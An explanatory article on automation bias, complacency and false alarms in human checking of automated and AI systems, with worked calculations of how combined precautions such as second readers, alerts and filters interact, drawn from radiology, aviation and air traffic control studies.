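# How precautions against automation-related human error affect one another

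## Automation-related errors and the precautions against them

People who work with automated systems make some mistakes they would not make without them. For example, they overlook a fault because no alarm sounded, or act on a recommendation that their instruments contradict. Researchers first described such mistakes in aviation and industrial control rooms, and later in medicine. Designers try to reduce these mistakes with precautions, in the form of design features, rules and training.

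Suppose a hospital uses AI software to read mammograms. The software outlines regions that may be cancerous, and a radiologist decides what to report. The hospital has taken four precautions. The software shows a confidence figure for each finding and raises an alert on scans that look urgent. The radiologists have had a morning's training in the software's typical mistakes, and a second radiologist reads every scan after the first.

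Each of the four precautions is justified, but together they may not give four times the protection of one, because they all rely on people and each changes the conditions under which the others work. A radiologist who trusts the confidence figures may spend only a few seconds on scans marked at 98 per cent, and will then miss a mistake the system made with high confidence. When a scan has no alert, she may assume that nothing is wrong. She may also look less carefully because she knows a colleague will check the scan, and the colleague, who sees the same outlines and figures, may make mistakes on the same scans.

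The usual argument for combining precautions is defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, describes this as using layers of independent safeguards so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. It gives vaccines, masks and hand-washing as an example. The argument depends heavily on the safeguards being independent. Vaccination doesn't change how well a mask filters air, though a vaccinated person may wear one less often. Precautions against human error mostly work by changing what people notice, believe or bother to check, so one precaution can easily interfere with another.

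### Omission and commission errors

An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not flag it. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation although other available information contradicts it. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the software left unmarked has made an omission error only if the missing flag was the reason. People also miss tumours without software, so to count omission errors properly, an experimenter has to know how many of the same problems people catch without an aid.

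Commission errors can be very common in scan reading. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The advice was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures are not estimates of error rates in a working clinic, but they are evidence that expertise is not sufficient protection.

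### What causes the errors

A precaution is normally meant to address one cause of error, called its target mechanism. Any change it causes in another cause of error is a side effect, which may be harmful or beneficial.

Lapsed vigilance is the oldest cause of automation-related error in the research literature. Vigilance means sustained attention to rare events that call for action, and people are bad at it. Drawing on laboratory work going back to 1950, Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the source, but she asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

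Complacency differs from failing attention, though the two can look the same to an observer. A complacent operator checks an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, but her attention may be working well and directed elsewhere. If a system fails once in a million cases and a failure does little harm, rare checks are sensible, so an observer who only counts checks cannot tell whether the operator is complacent.

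When people's trust in an aid does not match its reliability, they follow bad advice or reject good advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software, distinguishes over-reliance from disuse in its summary of the human research, and names false alarms as a frequent cause of disuse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites a 1992 finding by Lee and Moray that people tend to go along with a system when they trust it more than their own judgement. A precaution that makes people doubt themselves could therefore increase their reliance on an aid without changing their opinion of it.

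Overload leaves people too little time or mental effort to check the automation. The evidence for this plausible explanation is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that in some experiments people relied on automation more under time pressure, while in others they relied on it less. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of unsafe prescriptions, neither task complexity nor interruptions affected the errors.

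Responsibility can also become diffused when the people involved and the machine all seem to have the job of catching a problem, and none of them fully does it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that operators accept wrong outputs uncritically above all when their individual accountability is low.

Operators lose skill over months or years. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills and the recall of knowledge both decay without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored a process may be a novice again when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get this feel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to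 detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the concern that newcomers may never develop the skills they would need to step in.

### Complacency and automation bias as problems of attention

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Researchers long studied it mainly in people using decision aids, and studied complacency in people monitoring automatic systems. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that the two overlap. In both cases, people give too little attention to the raw information (the gauges, the image, the patient's record) that they could use to check the machine.

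Their account describes a feedback loop. An operator who has a favourable attitude to automation and uses a reliable, consistent system becomes prone to complacency. Whether this tendency affects behaviour depends on the situation, especially on whether other tasks compete for attention. If they do, the operator pays less attention to the raw information. This usually has no bad result because the system usually works, and that strengthens the habit. When the system fails, the operator misses the failure or follows the wrong advice. An operator who notices a failure trusts the system less afterwards and becomes less prone to complacency.

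Inattention can lead to commission errors in two ways. Some people follow automated advice without checking the source that contradicts it. Others check that source and still follow the advice, which Parasuraman and Manzey also attributed partly to inattention, because these people look at the reading but barely process it.

A later review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), found automation bias in people who had a single task, typically diagnosis, where the advice was hard to verify. Competing tasks are therefore not necessary for the bias, which challenges one part of the theory. The finding is still consistent with a role for attention, since people can easily skip a check that takes a great deal of mental effort even when they have nothing else to do. Lyell and Coiera also connected the bias with cognitive load.

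If Parasuraman and Manzey are broadly right, precautions are likely to have side effects. Attention is limited, so a precaution that draws it to one place will often take it from another. Changes in trust also shift attention, because people look less at whatever they think the machine is handling.

### An aid that prevents some errors and creates others

The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both effects in one experiment, which she describes in *Automation*, her final report on research for NASA. Each of 80 students flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. The waypoints and gauges produced 100 events in all.

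Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty advice, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid was right on 88 events, missed six and was wrong on six. The other students faced the same events without the aid.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
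|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

On the six silent events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and students without it 0.18. For these events Skitka counted any response, even an incorrect one, as a sign that the student had noticed. Students with the aid also made 3.92 of six possible commission errors; one student made none, and 23.1% made all six. The last figure in the table's third row comes from subtraction, and rounding or missing data has pushed it a hair above six. (Skitka's discussion puts accuracy on the silent events at 65%, but 2.44 misses in six leave 59%, the figure that Parasuraman and Manzey give.)

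The aid added about 11 correct responses where it was right and lost about six where it failed, which leaves the net benefit of five. A safety aid can therefore cause some errors while reducing the total. The net effect depends on how often the aid fails. Per event, the aid added about 0.13 of a correct response when it worked and lost about 0.52 when it failed. If the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the benefit would have vanished once the aid failed on roughly 20 events in 100, compared with 12 in 100 here. This is only a rough guide, because they would probably have trusted a worse aid less. The calculation also treats all errors as equal, although missing an engine fire is far more serious than missing a waypoint call.

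The aid announced 94% of events, but the students estimated that it announced about 81%. They underestimated it and still followed it when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate, so too high an opinion of the aid cannot fully explain their errors. A precaution that told them the true figure would have raised their estimate and might have made them check less. Responsibility also seems to have mattered. Students who felt more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation cannot show which came first.

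Studies in hospitals and clinics have likewise found that decision aids prevent some errors and introduce others. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct warnings greatly reduced prescribing errors, while missing warnings led to omission errors and wrong ones to commission errors. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed studies from several fields and concluded that decision aids mostly improve overall performance, but that researchers often fail to recognise the new errors these aids introduce. Trials that report only total accuracy will not reveal these errors.

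According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias persists with current AI, including in medical diagnosis, and its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

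### The main precautions and what else they touch

The table below pairs each common precaution with the mechanism it targets and one other mechanism it may affect. The third column lists possibilities for a designer to investigate. Researchers have tested some of them in experiments (Skitka later tested second crew members, training and reminders), while others are so far only reasonable suspicions.

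| Precaution | Target mechanism | Another mechanism it may touch |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or alert | Lapsed vigilance | Complacency: people may rely on silence |
| Confidence display | Miscalibrated trust | Complacency: people may check only the low-confidence cases |
| Explanation of the advice | Miscalibrated trust | Overload: an explanation takes effort to read and test |
| Training about automation errors | Complacency | Miscalibrated trust: people may start to reject good advice |
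| Reminder to verify | Complacency | Overload: every case now carries an extra demand |
| Own judgement before seeing the advice | Automation bias | Loss of skill: regular practice may slow it |
| Second checker | Lapsed vigilance in the first person | Diffused responsibility: each may leave the work to the other |
| Personal accountability | Diffused responsibility | Complacency: people may check more |
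| Regular work without the aid | Loss of skill | Miscalibrated trust: self-confidence changes, and reliance with it |
| Artificially frequent faults | Lapsed vigilance | Miscalibrated trust: the system looks worse than it is |
| Monitoring of the operator's attention | Lapsed vigilance | Complacency: people who feel protected may attend less |
| Automation of part of the work | Overload | Loss of skill: people practise less |

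Bainbridge already identified several of these links. She advised against artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting the system, and she warned that large numbers of flashing red lights confuse people. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reports that heavy verification and demanding explanations can make people more prone to automation bias, although active verification can reduce complacency on cases that are hard to evaluate.

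Even a diligent operator may gain nothing from an aid that needs checking. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer assistance than without it, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

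## Calculating the combined effect of two precautions

If two radiologists each miss 10% of tumours, a simple calculation predicts that both will miss a given tumour only 1% of the time. It assumes that the second radiologist misses a tenth of the tumours the first missed, and a tenth of 10% is 1%. This is the product rule, which multiplies the separate failure rates of several checks to find how often they all fail.

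Multiplying failure rates can make a long series of mediocre safeguards look extremely reliable. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the safeguards always fail on the same occasions, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing. The example concerns techniques for making AI systems safe, but the same arithmetic applies to precautions against human error.

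The product rule rests on two assumptions. The first is that a tumour the first radiologist has missed is no harder for the second to find than any other tumour. The other is that neither check changes how people carry out the other. The second radiologist must still miss only 10% of tumours when she knows that a colleague has already read the scan, and the first must read just as carefully when he knows that she will read it after him.

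The rule also applies to precautions that are not checks. If training halves the errors in a task and a better screen layout removes 40% of them, 30% should remain (0.5 × 0.6).

### Interaction on two scales

Two precautions interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. To measure this, a designer needs four error rates: with neither precaution (p00), with A alone (p10), with B alone (p01) and with both (p11). Suppose the rates are these:

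| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 20% | 12% |
| With A | 10% | 4% |

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives two standard measures of interaction, which epidemiologists use to study joint causes of disease. On the additive scale, interaction is p11 − p10 − p01 + p00. In the example this is 4 − 10 − 12 + 20, or plus 2 percentage points. A alone lowers the error rate from 20% to 10%, and B alone lowers it to 12%. If their effects simply added, using both would remove 18 points and leave 2%, but together they remove only 16 points and leave 4%.

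On the ratio scale, interaction is (p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01), and a value of 1 means no interaction. Here it is (4 × 20) / (10 × 12), or 0.67. A leaves half of the errors and B leaves 60%, so the product rule predicts an error rate of 6% with both. The actual rate is 4%, two-thirds of that. The pair therefore does better than predicted on this scale, although it does worse than predicted on the other.

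Additive and multiplicative measures of interaction often disagree in real data. VanderWeele and Knol use a study of lung cancer in which the risk was 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% for non-smokers with it, 0.95% for smokers without it and 4.5% for smokers with it. The additive interaction is 2.99 percentage points, so smoking and asbestos together do far more harm than the sum of their separate effects. The ratio measure is 0.78, so their combined risk ratio is less than the product of their separate risk ratios.

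In the example with A and B, the two predictions differ by 4 percentage points, which is the original error rate multiplied by the two fractional reductions (20% × 0.5 × 0.4). These are the errors that each precaution would have prevented on its own, so adding the reductions counts them twice. Two independent checks that both work will therefore always show a positive additive interaction, which is not a sign that one has interfered with the other. Adding the reductions can also predict a negative error rate, as it would if A removed 60% of errors and B removed 50%.

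VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both factors have any effect, they must interact on at least one of the scales. Saying that two precautions interact therefore gives readers almost no information without the scale and direction of the interaction.

### Which scale to use for a decision

A designer who wants to know how many errors a precaution will prevent needs the additive scale. In 1,000 cases, B prevents 80 errors where A is absent (200 fall to 120) and 60 where A is present (100 fall to 40). Suppose a hospital has two equally busy departments, one of which has A, and can afford B in only one of them. It should put B in the department without A. B will prevent 20 more errors per 1,000 cases there, even though it removes a smaller share of the errors (40%, compared with 60% in the department with A).

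VanderWeele and Knol illustrate the same point with a scarce drug. The drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio of cure rates is larger in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group and five in the second. Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction*, quote the 2007 STROBE guidelines for reporting epidemiological studies, which described a consensus that the additive scale is more appropriate for public health and clinical decisions.

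The ratio scale is still useful because it compares the pair's combined effect with the product rule's prediction. A value well above 1 is a reason to look for shared failures or interference, but it does not identify the cause. The explanatory paper for the guidelines, *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, warns that neither scale points to a particular biological mechanism, and the same applies to mechanisms of human error. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both measures, preferably with the four original rates.

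If a precaution helps when another is absent but does harm when it is present, the two interact on every scale. Suppose the error rate with both precautions were 11% instead of 4%. B would then reduce errors where A is absent (from 20% to 12%) but increase them where A is present (from 10% to 11%). VanderWeele and Knol call this a qualitative interaction. Their example is a breast cancer trial in which adding the drug tamoxifen was associated with better results for most patients, but with worse results for those under 50 with low levels of progesterone receptors. A designer with enough money may still want both precautions when the interaction is an ordinary additive one, but should leave B out wherever A is in use if B's effect reverses, even if B is free.

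All of these calculations assume that the four rates differ only because of A and B. VanderWeele and Knol describe a randomised housing programme for homeless adults and suppose that it prevented more hospital stays among people with part-time jobs. Employment might only be a sign of better mental health, in which case finding jobs for the others would not make the programme work better for them. Similarly, a hospital might find that alerts help trained radiologists more than untrained ones. If the radiologists chose whether to attend the training, the difference may come from who volunteered rather than from the training.

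### Three reasons why the product rule fails

#### Dependence between failures

Two checks are dependent if they tend to fail on the same cases, which can happen even when the people doing them never influence each other. Suppose that 10% of tumours are hard to see, and each of two radiologists misses 55% of those and 5% of the rest. Each radiologist then misses 10% overall, as in the first example. About 30% of the hard tumours (0.55 × 0.55) and 0.25% of the easy ones (0.05 × 0.05) get past both radiologists. This comes to 3.25% of all tumours, more than three times the 1% that the product rule predicts.

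Nuclear engineers include common-cause failures, which are failures that share an origin, in their risk calculations for power plants. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using generative models to write, defend and test software, argues that models that share an origin also share blind spots, so one model may introduce a flaw that the second fails to notice and the third never tests for.

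An aid can also make a person's errors resemble its own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which confidence was low. One form of AI assistance made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it had answered wrongly. Such an aid improves a person's judgment overall, but the person is still a poor safeguard against the aid's mistakes.

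Two precautions can also overlap less than expected by chance, which is one possible explanation for the good result with A and B. In 1,000 cases with 200 errors, A alone prevents 100, B alone prevents 80 and the two together prevent 160. If neither changes how the other works, they overlap on only 20 errors, compared with 40 if they were independent. This might happen if A mainly prevented omission errors and B mainly prevented commission errors.

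#### Competition for attention and time

Even if two checks fail on unrelated cases, the same person may have to carry out both. In Qi and Wang's (2026) mathematical model of people reviewing AI output, from *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, a reviewer who spends time t on a wrong output is assumed to correct it with probability 1 − e^(−t). The reviewer therefore corrects 39% of errors by spending half a unit of time on each and 63% by spending a full unit, so the second half-unit adds less than the first.

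The same curve can show what happens when two independent checks compete for a reviewer's time. With one unit of time each, each check misses 37% of errors, and the pair misses 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14%. If the reviewer has only one unit in total and divides it equally, each check misses 61%, and the pair misses 0.61 × 0.61, or about 37%. A single check would miss the same share in that time, so the second check adds nothing. If switching between the two uses up a fifth of the time, the pair misses 45%, which is worse than one check alone.

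Dividing the time can still be worthwhile when the checks find different errors. Suppose one check can reveal only half of the errors and the other only the other half. A reviewer who spends the whole unit of time on one check misses 68% of all errors, and a reviewer who divides it between the two misses 61%. A designer who adds a check without adding time should therefore have some reason to think it finds errors the existing check cannot.

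#### Behavioural adaptation

Behavioural adaptation is a change in what people do because they know or feel they are protected. Giving people more time to check will not necessarily prevent it, since they may still see no reason to.

Skitka's flight experiment suggests how large the effect could be. When the automated aid made no announcement, students who had it missed more than 13 times as many events as students who did not. Dependence cannot explain the difference, because both groups faced the same events. Competition might explain some of it, since the aid's announcements may have drawn attention away from the gauges.

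### How much adaptation cancels a precaution

Suppose an AI system makes an error in 10% of cases. A person checks 60% of the cases, chosen without regard to whether the AI is right, and finds 80% of the errors in them. She therefore catches 48% of all errors (0.6 × 0.8). The other 52% get through, leaving errors in 5.2% of cases.

The designer now adds an automatic filter that removes a fifth of the AI's errors before the person sees them, so the AI's error rate falls to 8%. If the person goes on checking as before, 52% of those errors get through, which amounts to 4.16% of all cases. If she checks less because the output looks cleaner, the benefit shrinks. It disappears when 8% × (1 − 0.8 × c) equals 5.2%, where c is the share of cases that she checks. This gives c = 43.75%, so if she checks less than about 44% of cases, more errors get through than before the filter was added.

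More generally, let c be the share of cases checked before the change, d the share of errors found in checked cases and f the share of AI errors that the filter removes. The break-even level of checking is [1 − (1 − cd) / (1 − f)] / d. A designer can calculate it without knowing the AI's own error rate. The table keeps the person's original c and d and varies f.

| Share of AI errors the filter removes | Errors getting through if checking stays at 60% | Break-even level of checking |
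|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.68% | 53% |
| 20% | 4.16% | 44% |
| 30% | 3.64% | 32% |
| 40% | 3.12% | 17% |
| 48% | 2.70% | 0% |

The weaker a precaution is, the more easily a drop in checking can offset its benefit. If a filter removes a tenth of the errors, the benefit is lost when the person's checking falls from 60% to 53%. A filter that removes 48% of the errors removes the same share as the person did before, so the result is no worse even if she stops checking altogether.

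People may also adapt by checking just as often but less carefully, which a manager who only counts checks would not notice. With the filter that removes a fifth of the errors, the person has to catch at least 35% of the remaining errors to keep the total missed from rising above what it was without the filter. If she still checks 60% of cases but the share of errors she finds in them drops from 80% to 58%, the filter no longer reduces the number of missed errors.

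The break-even level also depends on which errors the filter removes. If it removes only errors the person would have found on checking, the remaining errors are harder for her to find. She finds 75% of them in the cases she checks, and the break-even level rises to 47%. If the filter removes exactly the errors she could never have found, she finds all the remaining errors in the cases she checks. Only 3.2% of cases then go wrong at the old level of checking, and the break-even level falls to 35%. Two filters with the same score on a technical test can therefore differ a good deal in value.

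### Would people really cut their checking that far?

It is reasonable for the person to check somewhat less once the filter is in place, because 6.4% of her checks now find an error, down from 8%. If she reduces her checking by the same proportion, from 60% to 48% of cases, 4.93% of cases go wrong, compared with 5.2% before the filter. About three-quarters of the filter's potential benefit is lost. The overall result is worse than before only if she cuts her checking by more than 27% in response to the 20% fall in errors.

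Qi and Wang's model suggests when such an overreaction is likely. A worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker decides how long to review the result before starting another. The worker wants to complete as many successful projects as possible in the time available. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI never reduces the number of successes. If the worker overrates the AI by a large enough factor, a better AI can reduce that number, sometimes below what the worker would have achieved alone.

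An example with invented figures shows how this happens. Set-up takes an hour, and an hour of review corrects 63% of wrong outputs. The AI succeeds on its own in 30% of projects, but an overconfident worker believes that it succeeds in 50%. The model then gives these results for 100 hours of work:

| | Review time per project | Projects attempted | Share that fail | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
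| Without AI | 1.15 hours | 47 | 32% | 32 |
| With AI, judged correctly | 0.60 hours | 63 | 38% | 38 |
| With AI, overrated | None | 100 | 70% | 30 |

The second row matters as much as the third for safety, because even a worker who judges the AI correctly reviews so much less that a larger share of projects fails. The total number of successes rises only because the worker attempts more projects. That may be acceptable to a software company that can discard failed attempts, but a hospital cannot discard missed tumours. In the model, the share of failures keeps rising as the AI improves, until the AI is good enough for the worker to stop reviewing.

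Qi and Wang derived these effects mathematically and did not measure them in real workers. Their model also assumes that the AI and the reviewer fail independently, which is optimistic if the AI's mistakes are hard to spot. They argue plausibly that experience may not correct an inflated opinion of an AI, because the AI's performance varies from task to task and new versions arrive before people have learned the limits of the old ones.

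Incentives can reduce checking even when people have an accurate view of the system. If an AI makes one error in 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the cases she checks, she has to check 1,250 cases on average to find one. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that organisations may have to pay more to keep people vigilant as an AI becomes more reliable. A precaution that reduces the AI's errors may therefore raise the cost of keeping the human check at its old standard, and a designer should include that cost when comparing the precaution with others.

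## Warnings: false alarms, silence and attention

A warning system compares a measurement, such as a patient's heart rate or a risk score, with a threshold. It sounds an alarm when the measurement crosses the threshold and otherwise stays silent. Lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous cases but produces more false alarms. Designers usually favour a low threshold, because missing a bomb or a cardiac arrest is much worse than a needless interruption.

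People who use the system learn more from its record about its false alarms than about its misses. A nurse who walks to a bed and finds the patient well knows at once that the alarm was false. If the monitor misses a problem, she may find out hours later or never.

This experience affects both compliance, which means acting when a warning sounds, and reliance on silence, which means taking the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well. Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), where he calls reliance on silence "reliance".

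If people treated alarms and silence separately, false alarms would reduce only their compliance with alarms, and misses would reduce only their reliance on silence. That would be sensible, because the two errors are evidence about different things. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast but has never missed a fire, its owner has reason to ignore it while making toast but can still trust it when it is silent.

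### An experiment on false alarms and missed faults

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people treat compliance and reliance separately. Thirty-two students tracked a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 half-minute trials.

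One group worked without an aid, and the other three had a synthesised voice that announced faults. The voice was always right for one of these groups. For another, it announced all 40 faults but also gave 32 false alarms. For the last, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 faults. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect. In the table, higher sensitivity (d′) means the students were better at telling faults from normal readings.

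| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond on true-alarm trials | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Agreed with a true alarm | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with a false alarm | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreed with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with silence during a fault | – | – | – | 5% |

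Misses had the effect the theory predicts. Students whose aid missed most faults stopped relying on its silence and caught 95% of the faults it missed, but their tracking got worse because they were watching the gauge. When the aid did announce a fault, they responded as quickly as students with the perfect aid, so the misses had not reduced their compliance.

False alarms hurt performance more. Students who had experienced them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while students with no aid took 0.91 seconds on the same trials. Before any alarm had sounded, the students with the false-alarm aid also tracked the target worse than those with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues concluded that these students were checking the gauge while the aid was silent, although it never missed a fault and they had been warned only about false alarms.

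The evidence for this spillover comes from the tracking scores. It would not necessarily show in the rates of agreement with correct silence (92% and 93%), because a student who checks the gauge and finds no fault will also agree with the silence. Each group had only about eight students, and false alarms sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault, an extreme rate. Tracking did not differ significantly between the two groups with faulty aids. The experiment is therefore good evidence that false alarms harmed fault detection more than misses did, but not that they harmed tracking more.

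Dixon and colleagues offered three possible explanations. Frequent alarms may distract people. False alarms may also be so noticeable and annoying that people see the aid as generally unreliable, without distinguishing one kind of error from the other. Or people may look at the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alarm quickly, though it is then odd that they were so slow. The explanations matter for design because a quieter sound might solve distraction but would do little for a general loss of trust.

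### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Most warnings from even an accurate alarm can be false. Suppose 1 case in 100 is dangerous, and an alarm sounds in 95% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. In 10,000 cases, it will sound for 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, will be true.

The designer now adds a second alarm of the same quality, which fails independently of the first. The table shows what happens if the system warns when either alarm fires, or only when both do.

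| | Dangerous cases caught (of 100) | False alarms (in 9,900 safe cases) | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Either of two alarms | 99.75 | 965 | 9% |
| Both of two alarms | 90.25 | 25 | 78% |

If the system warns when either alarm fires, it catches nearly five more dangerous cases but gives 470 more false alarms. A case in which only one alarm fires is no more likely to be dangerous than a case picked at random, because the alarm that fires multiplies the odds of danger by 19 and the silent one divides them by 19.

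The second alarm's benefit depends on how people respond to warnings. If they ignore every case without a warning, the benefit disappears once their response rate to true warnings falls by 5% (from 90% to below 86%, for example). Their response rate might well fall further, since the share of warnings that are true drops by more than 40%. Permission prompts for coding agents, attention reminders in cars and notices about unusual cases can cause the same problem if most of them are needless.

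The new alarm can weaken the response to the old one if the system gives the same signal for both, or if people form a single opinion of "the alarms". If the two make different sounds, each is still right 16% of the time, and someone who judges them separately has no reason to trust either less.

A precaution that makes danger rarer also makes alarms less credible. If an automatic filter removes half of the dangerous cases before they reach the alarm, only 9% of the alarm's warnings are true, even though the alarm has not changed. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that silence also becomes more trustworthy. The filter therefore gives people more reason to ignore alarms and to rely on silence. For the same reason, a test in which a tenth of the cases are dangerous will make the alarm seem more reliable than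 it is in use, because 68% of its warnings will be true.

### Do people stop responding?

After many false alarms, people respond slowly to alarms or ignore them. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and it is well established in the laboratory. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when 39% or more of the alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

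Many people in such experiments match their response rate to the alarm's record, so that if a quarter of the alarms are true, they act on about a quarter of them. This is a poor strategy when they cannot tell true alarms from false ones. With the single alarm in the table, someone who acted on a random 16% of warnings would deal with only 15 of the 95 dangerous cases it caught. Adding a second alarm, so that either could give a warning, would make the outcome worse, because the same person would act on 9% of warnings and deal with only 9 dangerous cases.

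It would be better to respond to every alarm or to none, depending on the relative harm of missed dangers and needless responses. For the single alarm, responding to every warning is worthwhile if missing a danger is more than about five times as harmful as responding needlessly. In the experiment by Bliss and colleagues that Manzey and colleagues describe, only about 10% of participants followed either strategy.

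Evidence from air traffic control is more reassuring. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities and judged 47% of them to be false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to miss true alerts or respond late to them, and aircraft did not lose safe separation more often. The controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

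One possible reason for the difference is that more than half of these alerts were true, well above the level at which Getty's participants slowed down. Controllers also watch the traffic continuously as their main job, so they can judge an alert against what they already know. If they usually see a conflict coming, they may hardly depend on the alert. Good results among controllers are therefore weak evidence about people who need an alarm to notice a problem. The study also covered only five facilities, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

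Other air traffic systems have much worse records. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace as false. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en route centres were nuisance alerts. These estimates were based partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they cannot show whether controllers were ignoring alerts that mattered. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that most alerts received no response, but many of them were very brief.

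In medicine, people often call the problem alert fatigue. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) cites a review in which Meunier and colleagues examined 41 studies in primary care and found that alert overload and disrupted workflow were the most common barriers to introducing decision support. A doctor writing a prescription may also have to stop and search the patient's record to judge an alert, whereas a controller already has the traffic on screen.

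A high override rate does not prove that doctors have alert fatigue. If only 16% of alerts are correct, a doctor with perfect judgement will override 84% of them. A doctor with alert fatigue who dismisses alerts at random could have the same override rate. To tell the two apart, a hospital has to review a sample of the overridden alerts and count how many were correct.

### Alarms that draw attention to the wrong place

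An alarm that marks a place on a screen draws people's eyes there, which can cause errors even if they are properly suspicious of the alarm. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested professional airport screeners on X-ray images of cabin bags. Simulated software drew a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. The screeners also had to find guns and knives, which the software was not designed to detect.

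For every screener, the software correctly marked 48 of 64 bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms. One group saw wrong alarms only on harmless bags. Another group saw them only on bags that held a gun or a knife outside the frame, and the researchers call these alarms miscues. A third group saw both kinds. Among the 99 screeners in the final analysis, those who saw miscues missed more knives.

The total number of wrong alarms was the same in every group, so it cannot explain the difference. The result fits the researchers' prediction that a misplaced frame would distract screeners from searching the rest of the image, and that they would miss knives most often because knives are harder to spot than guns. A precaution against bombs can therefore weaken the search for knives, and a test that counts only bombs would not reveal this effect.

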